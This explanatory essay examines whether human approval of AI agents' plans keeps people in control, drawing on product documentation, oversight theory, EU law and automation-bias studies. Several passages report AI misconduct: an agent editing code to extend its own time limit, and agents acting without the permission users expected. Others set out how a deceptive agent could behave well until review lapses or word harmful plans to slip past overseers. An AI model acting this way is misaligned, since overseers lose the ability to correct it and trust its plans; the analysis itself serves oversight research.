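# Human approval of AI agents' plans: does it keep people in control?

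## What a plan approval step is and how to tell whether it works

In a plan approval step, an AI agent writes out what it intends to do, a person reads the plan, and the agent starts only after the person approves it. Several makers of coding agents and web-browsing agents have built this step into their products. It saves work, because a misunderstanding is easier to fix before a long task than after it. It is also supposed to keep a person in control of software that can spend money, send messages and delete files, but that is much harder to establish.

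An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as a browser, a file system or a payment service. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) gives nearly the same definition: a large language model combined with ordinary software so that it can call and run external tools. Approval matters because of these tools. A chatbot's mistake usually stays on the screen as text, but the same mistake by an agent can become a deleted file or an unintended transfer (Chen, Liu and colleagues, *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, 2026). The overseer is the person who has to give approval.

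### One task from request to result

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a small travel task from beginning to end. Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype from Microsoft, is an agent that operates a web browser while its user watches. In the example, an employee types in a request for a seat on tomorrow's shuttle to work.

Plan approval is a person's decision to accept or reject an agent's whole plan before any step runs. If the request is unclear, the agent first asks a question. It then writes a plan that lists the steps in plain language. Each step has a title, some detail and the name of the software component that will carry it out. The employee uses the plan editor to enter the correct booking link and settle the pick-up spot. Execution begins only when the employee presses "Accept Plan" or types "accept".

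The agent now works in the browser, where the employee can watch it, pause it or take over the mouse. The employee interrupts to pick a different seat by hand, then gives control back. The agent stops again at the payment because it needs the payment details and a yes to this particular booking. Giving a yes or no to one concrete action just before it happens is action approval. Afterwards the employee goes back through the agent's steps to check that it booked the right shuttle, which is output review.

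| | When | What the overseer sees | What the overseer can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan approval | Before any step runs | A written list of intended steps | Approve, edit, ask for another plan, or drop the task |
| Action approval | Just before one command, click or purchase | That one action, with some context | Allow or refuse it; in some products, take over |
| Output review | After the agent has finished | The result and a record of the steps | Accept it, ask for more work, undo what is still reversible |

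In Magentic-UI, the developer marks each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible, and this determines when the agent stops to ask the user for approval. Uploading a file always triggers a request, and scrolling never does. Clicking a button may be irreversible, so a second language model decides whether a person has to approve the click. This second model is an automatic reviewer, meaning a model that judges an agent's plans or actions in place of a person, or before one does.

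An overseer who reviews a plan sees the purpose of the work but few of its details. On three of the four benchmarks that Mozannar and colleagues ran, the median plan had two steps, and a step such as finding the latest papers on a subject can take many clicks and searches. A request to approve a single action is concrete, but it shows only one part of a longer job. Chen and colleagues also note that windows change and permission prompts appear after an agent has formed its plan, so even a careful reader of the plan could not have judged them.

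A plan can be flawed or deceptive, and the reader needs different skills to spot each problem. A flawed plan, such as the shuttle plan with the wrong booking link, would fail the task or cause harm but is not meant to mislead. A deceptive plan is written to hide what the agent will do, or why, from the overseer. If the shuttle plan listed only "check available seats" while the agent meant to send the employee's personal details to an outside site, knowing about shuttles would not help the overseer much. Overreach is an action that goes beyond the task the agent was given, and it can follow a flawed, deceptive or sound plan.

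### What a yes permits in current products

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, organises approval through what it calls permission modes. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Manual mode lets the agent read files without asking and little else, while auto mode lets everything run subject to background safety checks. Plan mode is for exploring before any change. The agent reads the code, runs commands to investigate and writes a plan, and in most sessions the software blocks edits to the code until the developer approves. (The exception is an interactive terminal session in which the developer has made it possible to skip permission checks altogether.)

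At the approval prompt, Anthropic lets the developer approve the plan and continue in auto mode, approve it but review each edit individually, or keep planning. The developer can also use a keyboard shortcut to open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it directly. Shift+Tab normally cycles through the modes, but it approves the plan while this prompt is open.

Approving a plan also changes the session's permission mode, which determines what the agent may do without asking. If the developer picks auto mode, ordinary edits to files in the project folder go ahead without review. Most other actions go to the classifier, an automatic reviewer meant to block actions that escalate beyond the request, touch unfamiliar infrastructure or seem to come from hostile text the agent has read. The actions it blocks by default include releases to production systems and mass deletion in cloud storage. It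 allows the agent to install software that the project already lists as required, and to push changes to the project's shared code repository, including the main branch. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the developer starts getting approval prompts again.

None of these limits restricts the agent to the plan. Rewriting a file outside the plan counts as an ordinary edit in the project folder, so the classifier does not check it. A developer who approves five steps for repairing a login page has therefore agreed to much more than those steps. The second answer, reviewing each edit, permits much less but produces many more prompts.

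Other coding agents have a similar stage. In xAI's *Plan Mode*, the agent drafts a plan for approval before it edits anything, and it can enter that mode unprompted when a task looks ambiguous. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source agent whose tools are read-only while it plans. Its later actions go through a separate approval system with manual, semi-automatic and automatic levels.

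Accepting a plan in Magentic-UI gives the agent only limited permission to act. Users can add, delete, edit or regenerate steps before accepting the plan. Microsoft Research's *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent* explains that the agent still asks before taking actions it considers irreversible. Users can also make it ask before every action. If the agent decides partway through that the plan is inadequate, perhaps because a website is unreachable, it needs the user's permission to use a new one.

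Anthropic's browsing agent has had versions with and without plan approval. In the older side panel, described in Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, the plan lists the websites the agent will use and its approach, and the user chooses "Approve plan" or "Make changes". Once the plan is approved, the agent works independently within those bounds, but it still asks before downloading a file or entering sensitive information. Anthropic promises that it will not deviate from the plan without permission. The newer panel has no plan to approve. In its manual setting, the agent asks the user before each action, while in the default setting an automatic reviewer does the checking.

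Microsoft has moved in a similar direction. *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5*, published by Microsoft Research in May 2026, presents a successor to Magentic-UI that plans as it works and pauses for approval at "critical points" such as payments and logins. Microsoft AI Frontiers' *MagenticLite* page still links to the older version. At least in these two cases, oversight of browsing agents now relies more on approval of individual actions than on approval of a complete plan.

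### Catch rate, false rejection rate and approval rate

Three rates describe how an overseer handles requests. The catch rate is the share of bad plans or actions that the overseer stops. The false rejection rate is the share of sound ones that the overseer stops. The approval rate is the share of all requests that the overseer approves. It is the easiest to collect, since it needs only a log of decisions, but it is weak evidence of whether the review works.

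In an invented case, 20 of 1,000 plans are bad. A careful overseer stops 80% of the bad plans and 1% of the good ones. Another overseer rejects 3% of the plans at random without reading any.

| Overseer | Bad plans stopped (of 20) | Good plans stopped (of 980) | Approval rate | Bad plans that go ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | 16 | about 10 | 97.4% | 4 |
| Rejects 3% at random | 0.6 on average | about 29 | 97.0% | 19.4 on average |
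| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 20 |

The approval rates of the careful overseer and the random one differ by less than half a percentage point, yet nearly five times as many bad plans get past the random one. The algebra shows why. If *b* is the share of bad plans, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false rejection rate, then

approval rate = 1 − [*b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*].

With *b* at 2%, going from catching no bad plans to catching all of them lowers the approval rate by only two points, and a small change in how often the overseer rejects good plans can hide that difference. An approval rate of 97% is compatible with any catch rate, from zero if the overseer rejects about 3.1% of good plans to 100% if the overseer rejects about 1.0% of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a 97% approval rate for that product's permission prompts, but we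 cannot tell from that figure alone whether users are careful or careless.

The catch rate also has to be read alongside the false rejection rate, because an overseer who rejects every plan catches all the bad ones. The gap between the two rates shows how well the overseer can tell good plans from bad. The random overseer has no such ability, since it rejects 3% of the bad plans and 3% of the good ones.

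To measure either rate, someone has to know which plans were bad, and a log of clicks doesn't show that. Researchers can plant bad plans in an experiment, or experts can review real ones afterward. An edit should probably be credited as a catch only if it removes the harmful step. Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use Magentic-UI for an hour each, and seven of them edited plans, usually to add personal preferences. One participant admitted to being lenient on the plans because the system was still unfamiliar. A high rate of editing is evidence that people engage with plans, but it doesn't establish that they catch the bad ones.

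### Three questions for any approval step

An approval step keeps a person in control if the overseer notices bad plans and can change what happens, and if the agent then keeps to what the overseer approved. A good catch rate is therefore not enough on its own.

Controls only help if the user notices that something is wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone buying museum tickets through an agent. The user can edit the plan to prefer the museum's own website, take over the browser, or refuse the payment, but none of this helps if the agent has picked the wrong day and the user does not see it. The user follows the agent's work through the trace, the paper's term for the information an agent displays about its plan, actions and reasons. In the paper's first study, people had the trace and all of these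 controls, yet ten of twelve attempts to work out the savings from an annual aquarium pass ended with a wrong answer. This was mostly a failure of output review, since many of the errors arose during execution, but it shows that having controls does not guarantee that people are in control.

Researchers use several terms for lapses of attention that can affect whether a person notices a problem. Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little because it usually works. Automation bias means following an automated suggestion even when other available evidence contradicts it. Habituation means paying less attention to a message after seeing it repeatedly, and approval fatigue means tending to approve requests without reading them after receiving many.

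An overseer can change what an agent does only if the product stops to ask and then acts on the reply. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that some did not always ask. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which runs a remote browser, they found no way to set permissions, and the agent opened Gmail without asking, although the same step required permission outside that browser. The Claude chatbot, set to "Needs approval", sometimes let an automatic reviewer decide without telling the user, and in one case it created an email draft that way. Michael and Roesner conclude that such products can appear to give users control while reducing it. In the Magentic-UI study, three participants were disappointed that the agent had not taken up their changes to the plan, and four wanted a third option besides yes and no when the agent asked about an action, so that they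 could redirect it.

Keeping to the plan is hard to define because a useful agent has to adapt when a seat sells out or a page will not load. Magentic-UI handles this by returning to the user with a new plan. But the agent's own model determines whether a new plan is necessary, so the user is never asked about drift that the model classifies as normal progress. Four of the 12 participants said the agent had followed their plans faithfully, which is encouraging, but the tasks were short and the participants were reporting an impression.

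In Claude Code, the overseer can set a limit in conversation, such as "don't push", and the classifier will then block matching actions. Anthropic warns that this protection can disappear, because the classifier looks for the limit in the conversation each time it checks an action, and the software may drop the message that contained it when condensing a long session. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, a setting outside the conversation that blocks the action in every mode.

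## Theories of consent and control, and what they predict

### The case for asking first

The strongest argument for plan approval is that it makes misunderstandings easy to correct. The employee who wants a shuttle can fix a wrong pick-up spot before the agent acts on it. This takes little effort from the overseer, who can spot a misunderstanding just by skimming the plan.

The other arguments for approval depend on the overseer paying attention. One is that approval keeps authority, and therefore responsibility, with a person. When OpenAI introduced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", since the agent would ask before consequential actions and they could interrupt it at any point. *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh's study for the research institute Data & Society, quotes that line as a clear example of what people expect from human oversight.

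Another claim is that a person can stop an irreversible act only before it happens. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) sharply criticises current approval steps but accepts that people need to oversee agents while the agents are working. Developers build agents for tasks that nobody has spelled out in advance, so testers cannot list every sequence of actions an agent might take. A review of the finished output misses some errors and comes too late for others.

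### Is a yes to a plan informed consent?

Medical ethicists commonly set four conditions for informed consent to an operation. The doctor must disclose what the operation involves and what could go wrong, and the patient must understand it. The patient must also decide without being forced or manipulated, and must authorise the operation rather than just go along with it. A signature on a form does not by itself make the operation permissible. Approval of an AI agent's plan has the same outward form, in that a person is given an explanation and then agrees.

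Plans fall short most clearly on disclosure. A plan lists steps but may include little about what approval permits. For example, a developer who approves a plan in Claude Code and picks auto mode also lets the agent edit project files that the plan never mentioned. Plans also go out of date, because agents revise them when they meet errors or missing information. Passi and Singh call the difference between what the user asks for and what the agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". They give the example of the AI Scientist, a system for automating research that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When its experiments ran over a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. An honest plan for that work might have read "run the experiments", and no reader could have foreseen the problem from that. If a plan is deceptive, the disclosure comes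 from the party with something to hide, and an agent faces no penalty comparable to that of a surgeon, who can lose the right to practise for lying on a consent form.

Understanding depends on the reader as much as on the plan. Mitchell and colleagues point out that even experts rely too much on AI when the work is slightly outside their field, as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar programming language. Such a developer can follow every sentence of a plan but be unable to tell whether a step is dangerous. Fluent writing may make this worse, since some users take it as a sign of accuracy.

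Voluntariness seems easy to satisfy when the user asked for the task and can drop it. An employee with an output target is less free, because reading plans carefully slows the work down. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that employers remove targets that discourage scrutiny. An agent that has learned to write whatever wins approval could also manipulate the person approving its plans.

A log records every click on "approve" as an authorisation, whatever the person had in mind. But consent in the moral sense has to be consent to something in particular. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets a strict legal standard for people who appear in intimate images, whose consent must be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". Approving a two-step plan that may lead to a hundred clicks is hardly specific. Action approval is more specific,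 because a person who approves a payment is consenting to that particular payment.

A deeper mismatch between consent and approval is that patients consent to risks to their own bodies, while an agent that deletes a shared database harms colleagues and customers who never saw the plan. The overseer can't consent for them and acts more as their guard. Even when the risks are the overseer's own, valid consent doesn't show that the approval step works as a safeguard, since a patient can give fully informed consent to an operation that goes wrong. The safeguard works only if someone would have stopped a bad plan, which is a question about control.

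### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where many governments and campaigners endorsed it without defining it precisely. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define it. They first reject the idea that having a human in the loop is enough, since a person whose job is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on" controls very little.

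Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven built on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. According to that theory, people are responsible for an action if the decision process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting under a powerful drug fails the first test, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended both tests to people and machines acting together, and called the extended tests tracking and tracing.

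Tracking means that the whole system, including people and machines, responds to the relevant human reasons and facts. Good results are not enough to show that a system does this. The idea draws on Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which concerns what would happen if the facts were different. For example, an image classifier told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but researchers then noticed that it was responding to snow in the background and would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

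An overseer can make the same mistake. Suppose a manager approves plans that are neatly laid out and rejects untidy ones. As long as the tidy plans are also the sound ones, the manager's record is excellent, but the manager would also approve a tidy plan to wipe the customer database. The catch rate and the false rejection rate roughly measure tracking in an approval step, because they show how the overseer's answer changes when the plan changes from good to bad.

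However, the overseer is only one part of the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that a system can track human reasons through its designers or the rules around it, even if nobody makes a decision at the last moment. In their example, a separate lane can keep a self-driving car under control even if the car cannot deal safely with cyclists. A setting that blocks an agent from deleting files works in a similar way. On this account, people could keep meaningful control over an agent whose plans nobody reads, if the agent and its limits respond reliably enough to their reasons. The theory leaves open how reliable is enough and whose reasons count, to be settled case by case.

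Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system who is in a position to understand both what the system can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail even when everyone means well. Programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. This creates a responsibility gap, because nobody has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility.

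An approval prompt can easily produce this division. The agent's developer knows that the agent sometimes departs from its plans, but regards approval as the user's decision. The user accepts the decision as their own, but believes that the agent will do what the plan describes. The person recorded in the log as responsible therefore lacks the understanding that tracing requires.

Passi and Singh turn the idea of control into four more practical requirements. Overseers need enough *knowledge* of what the agent can do and how it tends to fail, and enough *observation* of its steps and assumptions as well as its output. They also need *control*, meaning the ability to direct the agent, for instance by limiting its tools or forbidding certain actions. *Timely intervention*, which depends on the other three, means being able to pause, redirect or undo the agent's work before errors build up.

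Passi and Singh found that, in the systems they observed, companies put most effort into intervention, and sometimes control, while neglecting knowledge and observation. They suggest this is because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of an agent's work. Plan approval gives people control early, when changes are easy to make. But it lets them observe only what the agent says it intends to do, and it assumes they already have the necessary knowledge.

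### Bainbridge and the monitor's impossible task

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described a similar problem in automated factories in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automated a process because they considered the human operator unreliable, but left the operator the tasks they had not managed to automate, including noticing when the automation failed. Bainbridge argued that this made the operator's job harder. Skills fade without practice, so an operator who has spent years watching a plant run itself may be a beginner again when they have to take over, and they will probably have to do so in unusual conditions.

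Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep their attention on a display for no more than about half an hour when little was happening on it. She added that making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Her deepest objection is that the operator's job of checking the computer's decisions is impossible. The company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, faster and with more factors taken into account. The operator cannot recompute those decisions and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge asked on what basis human judgement can overrule the machine if that judgement was too weak to make the decision.

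Some of this doesn't apply to plan approval. The agent stops and waits for an answer, so the overseer doesn't have to watch a dial for hours. Bainbridge recommended that where people must check a computer's decisions, the computer should decide by methods and at a pace they can follow, even if that is less efficient. A short plan in plain language comes close to that. The task isn't always impossible either, because the overseer still knows best what they wanted.

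Her point about rare failures does apply to agents. She wrote that operators will not watch a display if the computer behind it hardly ever fails. This predicts that overseers will catch a smaller share of bad plans as plans get better, and that they will be least prepared for the few bad plans that remain. Later experiments on automation complacency tested the general claim.

### Laws that require an overseer

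If people are poor at overseeing algorithms, a law that requires them to do it could leave the public worse off than no law. Green (2021) makes this argument about government algorithms used in decisions about citizens, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people cannot perform the oversight these policies demand. The requirement lets an agency defend a doubtful algorithm on the ground that an official checks every decision. When the algorithm fails, the blame shifts from the agency and the vendor to that official. Passi and Singh apply the existing term "moral crumple zones" to people in this position, because they absorb the blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs a crash.

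Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. Policymakers have generally not adopted this approach. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, writes that American policymakers are still making a human in the loop their default safeguard.

Green's argument fits some uses of agents better than others. A person who approves a bad shuttle booking suffers the consequences, so they have a reason to check it, and no institution is using their approval to avoid blame. An employee who approves changes to a customer database is much closer to the official Green describes. In both cases, the argument depends on the factual claim that the overseer does not catch the errors. If a company could show that people catch most errors at its approval step,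 most of the objection would no longer apply.

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the companies that develop these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. This list resembles Passi and Singh's four requirements and, like them, sets no catch rate.

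Article 14 also does not generally require anyone to approve an action in advance. It makes an exception for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before the organisation acts on it. The law allows exemptions from this requirement in areas such as policing and border control.

The AI Act's wording on automation bias is weak. Providers must enable overseers to stay aware that people may rely on the output automatically or too much. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, observe that this is the only psychological bias the Act names, and that the Act requires awareness of the bias without directly regulating it. They also consider the duty misplaced, because it falls on the provider, while the bias arises in the workplace of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.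 Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary skills, but it has no matching duty about bias. Enforcement would be difficult because a court would need to know what an unbiased overseer should have decided.

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed it. The amended *Article 113* sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for a first group of high-risk systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* identifies these as the systems in Annex III of the Act, which lists sensitive uses in areas such as education and asylum. It gives August 2028 for systems covered by Annex I, which concerns regulated products. The European Parliament and Council attributed the postponement to delays in producing technical standards and in setting up the national bodies that will check compliance.

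Most uses of agents will probably fall outside Article 14 even then. Laux and Ruschemeier cite a Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the European market are high-risk, a classification that depends on a system's purpose. An agent that repairs a login page is unlikely to qualify, while one that ranks university applicants might. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, human involvement has no effect on whether a system counts as high-risk, so a company cannot avoid the classification by adding an approval button. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the guidelines are not strictly binding, though regulators will take them into account.

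### Does overseeing agents wear people out?

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues go further than Bainbridge and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person who uses an agent all day practises the underlying work less and answers prompt after prompt. Over time, they argue, this person loses the skill and attention that a good review needs. Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh work at the AI company Hugging Face, and their co-author Samir Passi is at Data & Society.

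Their most original argument is that training can make approvals less informative. Developers often train models on human feedback, and they judge deployed agents partly by how users respond. A tired overseer approves a poor plan that an alert one would reject, if it reads smoothly. If the developer counts such approvals as successes, training can come to favour plans that are confident and easy to skim. People check these plans less carefully, so the next round of approvals is even less informative. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever the developer rewards approval as a stand-in for correct work.

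Mitchell and colleagues reply to several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. They respond that people rarely study explanations closely and sometimes trust a system more because it offers one. A third is that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary. They consider that unproven and doubt that training on user preferences will produce such models, because users tend to prefer the fluent, agreeable answers that make them less vigilant.

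The replies are reasonable, but the evidence behind the thesis is uneven. Much of it comes from other kinds of automation, from developers' own accounts of boredom, and from studies of chatbots, including early findings on brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Mitchell and colleagues themselves call the feedback loop "potential". This problem is common in the field. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most work on AI oversight as either conceptual or limited to controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks.

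If overseeing wears people out, as the thesis claims, they should catch a smaller share of bad plans after months of use, even if the agent produces bad plans at the same rate. Researchers could test this with a remedy that Mitchell and colleagues propose, in which an employer plants known errors in an agent's output and checks whether the overseer catches them. Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert would make them stop trusting it, so the planted errors would have to be few.

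### When reading a plan is worth the time

People may also stop reading plans for a simpler reason, which is that reading no longer pays. Let *p* be the chance that a plan is flawed, *c* the chance that a reader catches the flaw, *L* the loss if the flawed plan goes ahead, and *k* the cost of reading. Reading is worth the time only if

*p* × *c* × *L* > *k*.

Suppose a flawed plan does 400 units of harm, a reader catches half of the flawed plans, and the time spent reading each plan is worth 2 units. Reading a plan then prevents 10 units of harm on average if one plan in 20 is flawed, but only 1 unit if one in 200 is. Reading breaks even when one plan in 100 is flawed, and is not worth the time when flaws are rarer.

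| Flawed plans | Overseer | Average loss from flaws, per plan | Cost of reading | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 20 | Reads | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| 1 in 20 | Approves unread | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 in 200 | Reads | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 in 200 | Approves unread | 2 | 0 | 2 |

An overseer who follows this rule reads plans while the agent performs poorly and stops once it performs well. The total cost per plan falls from 12 to 2, and the number of flawed plans that go ahead falls from 25 to five in every 1,000. The share of flawed plans that the overseer catches also falls, from 50% to zero. Approval has become a formality, but the overseer would lose money by going back to careful reading.

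A better agent can, however, lead to more damage. When one plan in 90 is flawed, the overseer still reads the plans, and damage averages about 2.2 per plan. When one in 110 is flawed, the overseer has stopped reading, and the average is about 3.6. The overseer still gains overall from the time saved, but the damage may fall on other people. If customers bear 300 of the 400 in damage from each uncaught flaw, a self-interested overseer weighs only the remaining 100 and stops reading once fewer than one plan in 25 is flawed.

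The model differs from Mitchell and colleagues' account in its predictions about attention. Overseers who skip reading to save time should start reading again when the stakes are visibly higher, for example when a plan mentions a payment. Overseers whose skill has decayed may read the plan and still miss the flaw. Either explanation could account for the approval of bad plans, so an experiment would have to vary the stakes to tell them apart.

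The calculation also assumes that the overseer has a fair idea of the average loss. Suppose that one flaw in 1,000 causes a loss of a million and the rest cause losses of 400. The average loss is then about 1,400, and reading is worthwhile even at one flaw in 200 plans, because it prevents an average loss of about 3.5 per plan and takes only 2. But the million loss occurs only once in 200,000 plans on average, so most overseers will never see it and will conclude from experience that reading is a waste of time. If losses have no upper limit, the average may not be finite, and the comparison then can't show whether reading is worthwhile. The average is also a poor guide for a company that a single bad plan would bankrupt, because the company could not then benefit from the time saved on other plans.

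A second assumption is that flaws occur at random, whether or not anyone reads the plan. This is reasonable for honest mistakes, but a deceptive agent could behave well until the overseer stops reading, so a long run of good plans would be no evidence that the next one is safe. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent able to predict what an overseer will skip could tailor its plans, explanations or timing to take advantage of this. A deceptive agent could also word a harmful plan carefully, so that an overseer who does read it is less likely to notice the harm.

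Game theorists study this kind of problem as an inspection game, in which the inspector has to check often and unpredictably enough that cheating brings no expected gain. Suppose the agent loses four times as much when it is caught as it gains when a harmful plan gets through, and the overseer has a 50% chance of catching a bad plan on reading it. The overseer then has to read more than 40% of all plans, picked at random, to deter the agent. If the agent loses only as much when caught as it gains from success, it breaks even on harmful plans even when the overseer reads every plan. These calculations assume that being caught matters to the agent. When deterrence works, the overseer spends all that time reading harmless plans.

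## Earlier studies of automation, warnings and consent

Most predictions about people who approve agents' plans come from research done before the agents existed. Psychologists asked students and pilots to supervise automated flight systems, and computer scientists recorded how people responded to permission lists, consent forms and browser warnings. Plans are longer than warnings, appear less often and vary more, and the person reading a plan usually wrote the request that led to it. Because of these differences, some of the older results underestimate how well plan approval works, and others overestimate it.

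### Watching a machine that usually works

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested Bainbridge's claim, made ten years earlier, that operators stop watching a machine that hardly ever fails. Forty people used a desktop flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks while a computer monitored the gauges and corrected most malfunctions. The participants were supposed to notice any malfunctions the computer missed.

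*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in more detail what appears to be the first part of this work. Twenty-four adults faced 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block. In the constant condition, the computer handled the same number in each block, 14 for some participants and 9 for others. In the variable condition, it alternated between 14 and 9. After the fourth block, people in the variable condition caught more than 80% of the malfunctions that the computer missed. In the constant condition, the catch rate stayed low. It improved when the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, but never reached the variable group's level.

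People were just as inattentive whether the constant computer missed two malfunctions per block or seven. The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than Bainbridge's, that people became inattentive because the computer's performance was steady, even when it was poor. This suggests that an overseer could also become complacent about a mediocre agent if its performance was consistent.

When watching the gauges was the only task, people detected failures very well, however reliable the computer was. The researchers had also told participants in the 1992 experiment to concentrate on steering and fuel, so some of them neglected the gauges partly because they were following instructions. Plan approval looks more like the single-task condition, because the agent stops and the overseer has one text to read. An overseer who is running four agents, or answering email while the agent works,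 loses that advantage. Requests to approve a single action often arrive in the middle of other work, which is closer to the conditions that produced complacency.

The best-known experiment on automation bias also used a flight simulator. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published it in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, and Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the full design. Eighty students followed a moving target with a joystick and responded to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and the map were always right.

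Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Too much faith in the aid doesn't seem to explain this, because the students guessed on average that it was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%.

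Researchers call it an omission error when someone misses an event, and a commission error when someone follows a wrong instruction. An overseer who fails to notice that a plan for moving a database includes no backup makes an omission error. An overseer who approves a booking link despite having reason to know that it is out of date makes a commission error. Checking took much less effort in the simulator, where a glance was enough, than it does for a plan whose flaws may lie in files the overseer hasn't opened. But the students had a joystick in one hand and only ten seconds to respond, while an overseer can take longer to review a plan.

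Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) said the result should set off "alarm bells" about cockpit design. But students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for students without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and lost about 6 on the 12 where it failed. The aid would do more harm than good if an error on one of those 12 events were more than about 1.8 times as harmful as an error on one of the other 88.

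Skitka also tested several remedies on 144 other students, some working in pairs and some alone. The researchers told one group that it could check the aid's instructions, told another that it must, and taught a third about omission and commission errors. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" with every instruction. Working in pairs, being told to check and seeing the reminder made no measurable difference. Teaching students about the errors reduced only commission errors, from 3.84 out of six under the ordinary instructions to 2.59. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern for training and for pairs.

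Adding "review carefully" to an approval window will probably achieve about as much as the word "Verify" did. The result for pairs is weaker evidence against asking a second person to approve a plan, because the second student sat beside the first and had multiplication problems to solve. Nobody tested a reviewer who reads the plan independently.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested another common proposal, making people accountable, on pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in an analysis after the experiment, and those pilots may have been more careful to begin with. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming signs that had never been on the display. Someone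 overseeing an AI agent may likewise falsely remember checking a plan.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this literature in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They concluded that complacency arises when several tasks compete for attention, that both experts and novices show it, and that practice alone doesn't remove it. They found automation bias in experts too, and wrote that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Training can still reduce the resulting errors, however. In Skitka's experiment, it cut commission errors by about a third, which would be worth having at an approval step.

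Expertise helps people resist bad automated advice, but only partly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. When the rating was correct, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%.

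### When bad plans are rare

People who search for something miss it more often when it is rarely there. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for a tool in cluttered pictures that resembled luggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

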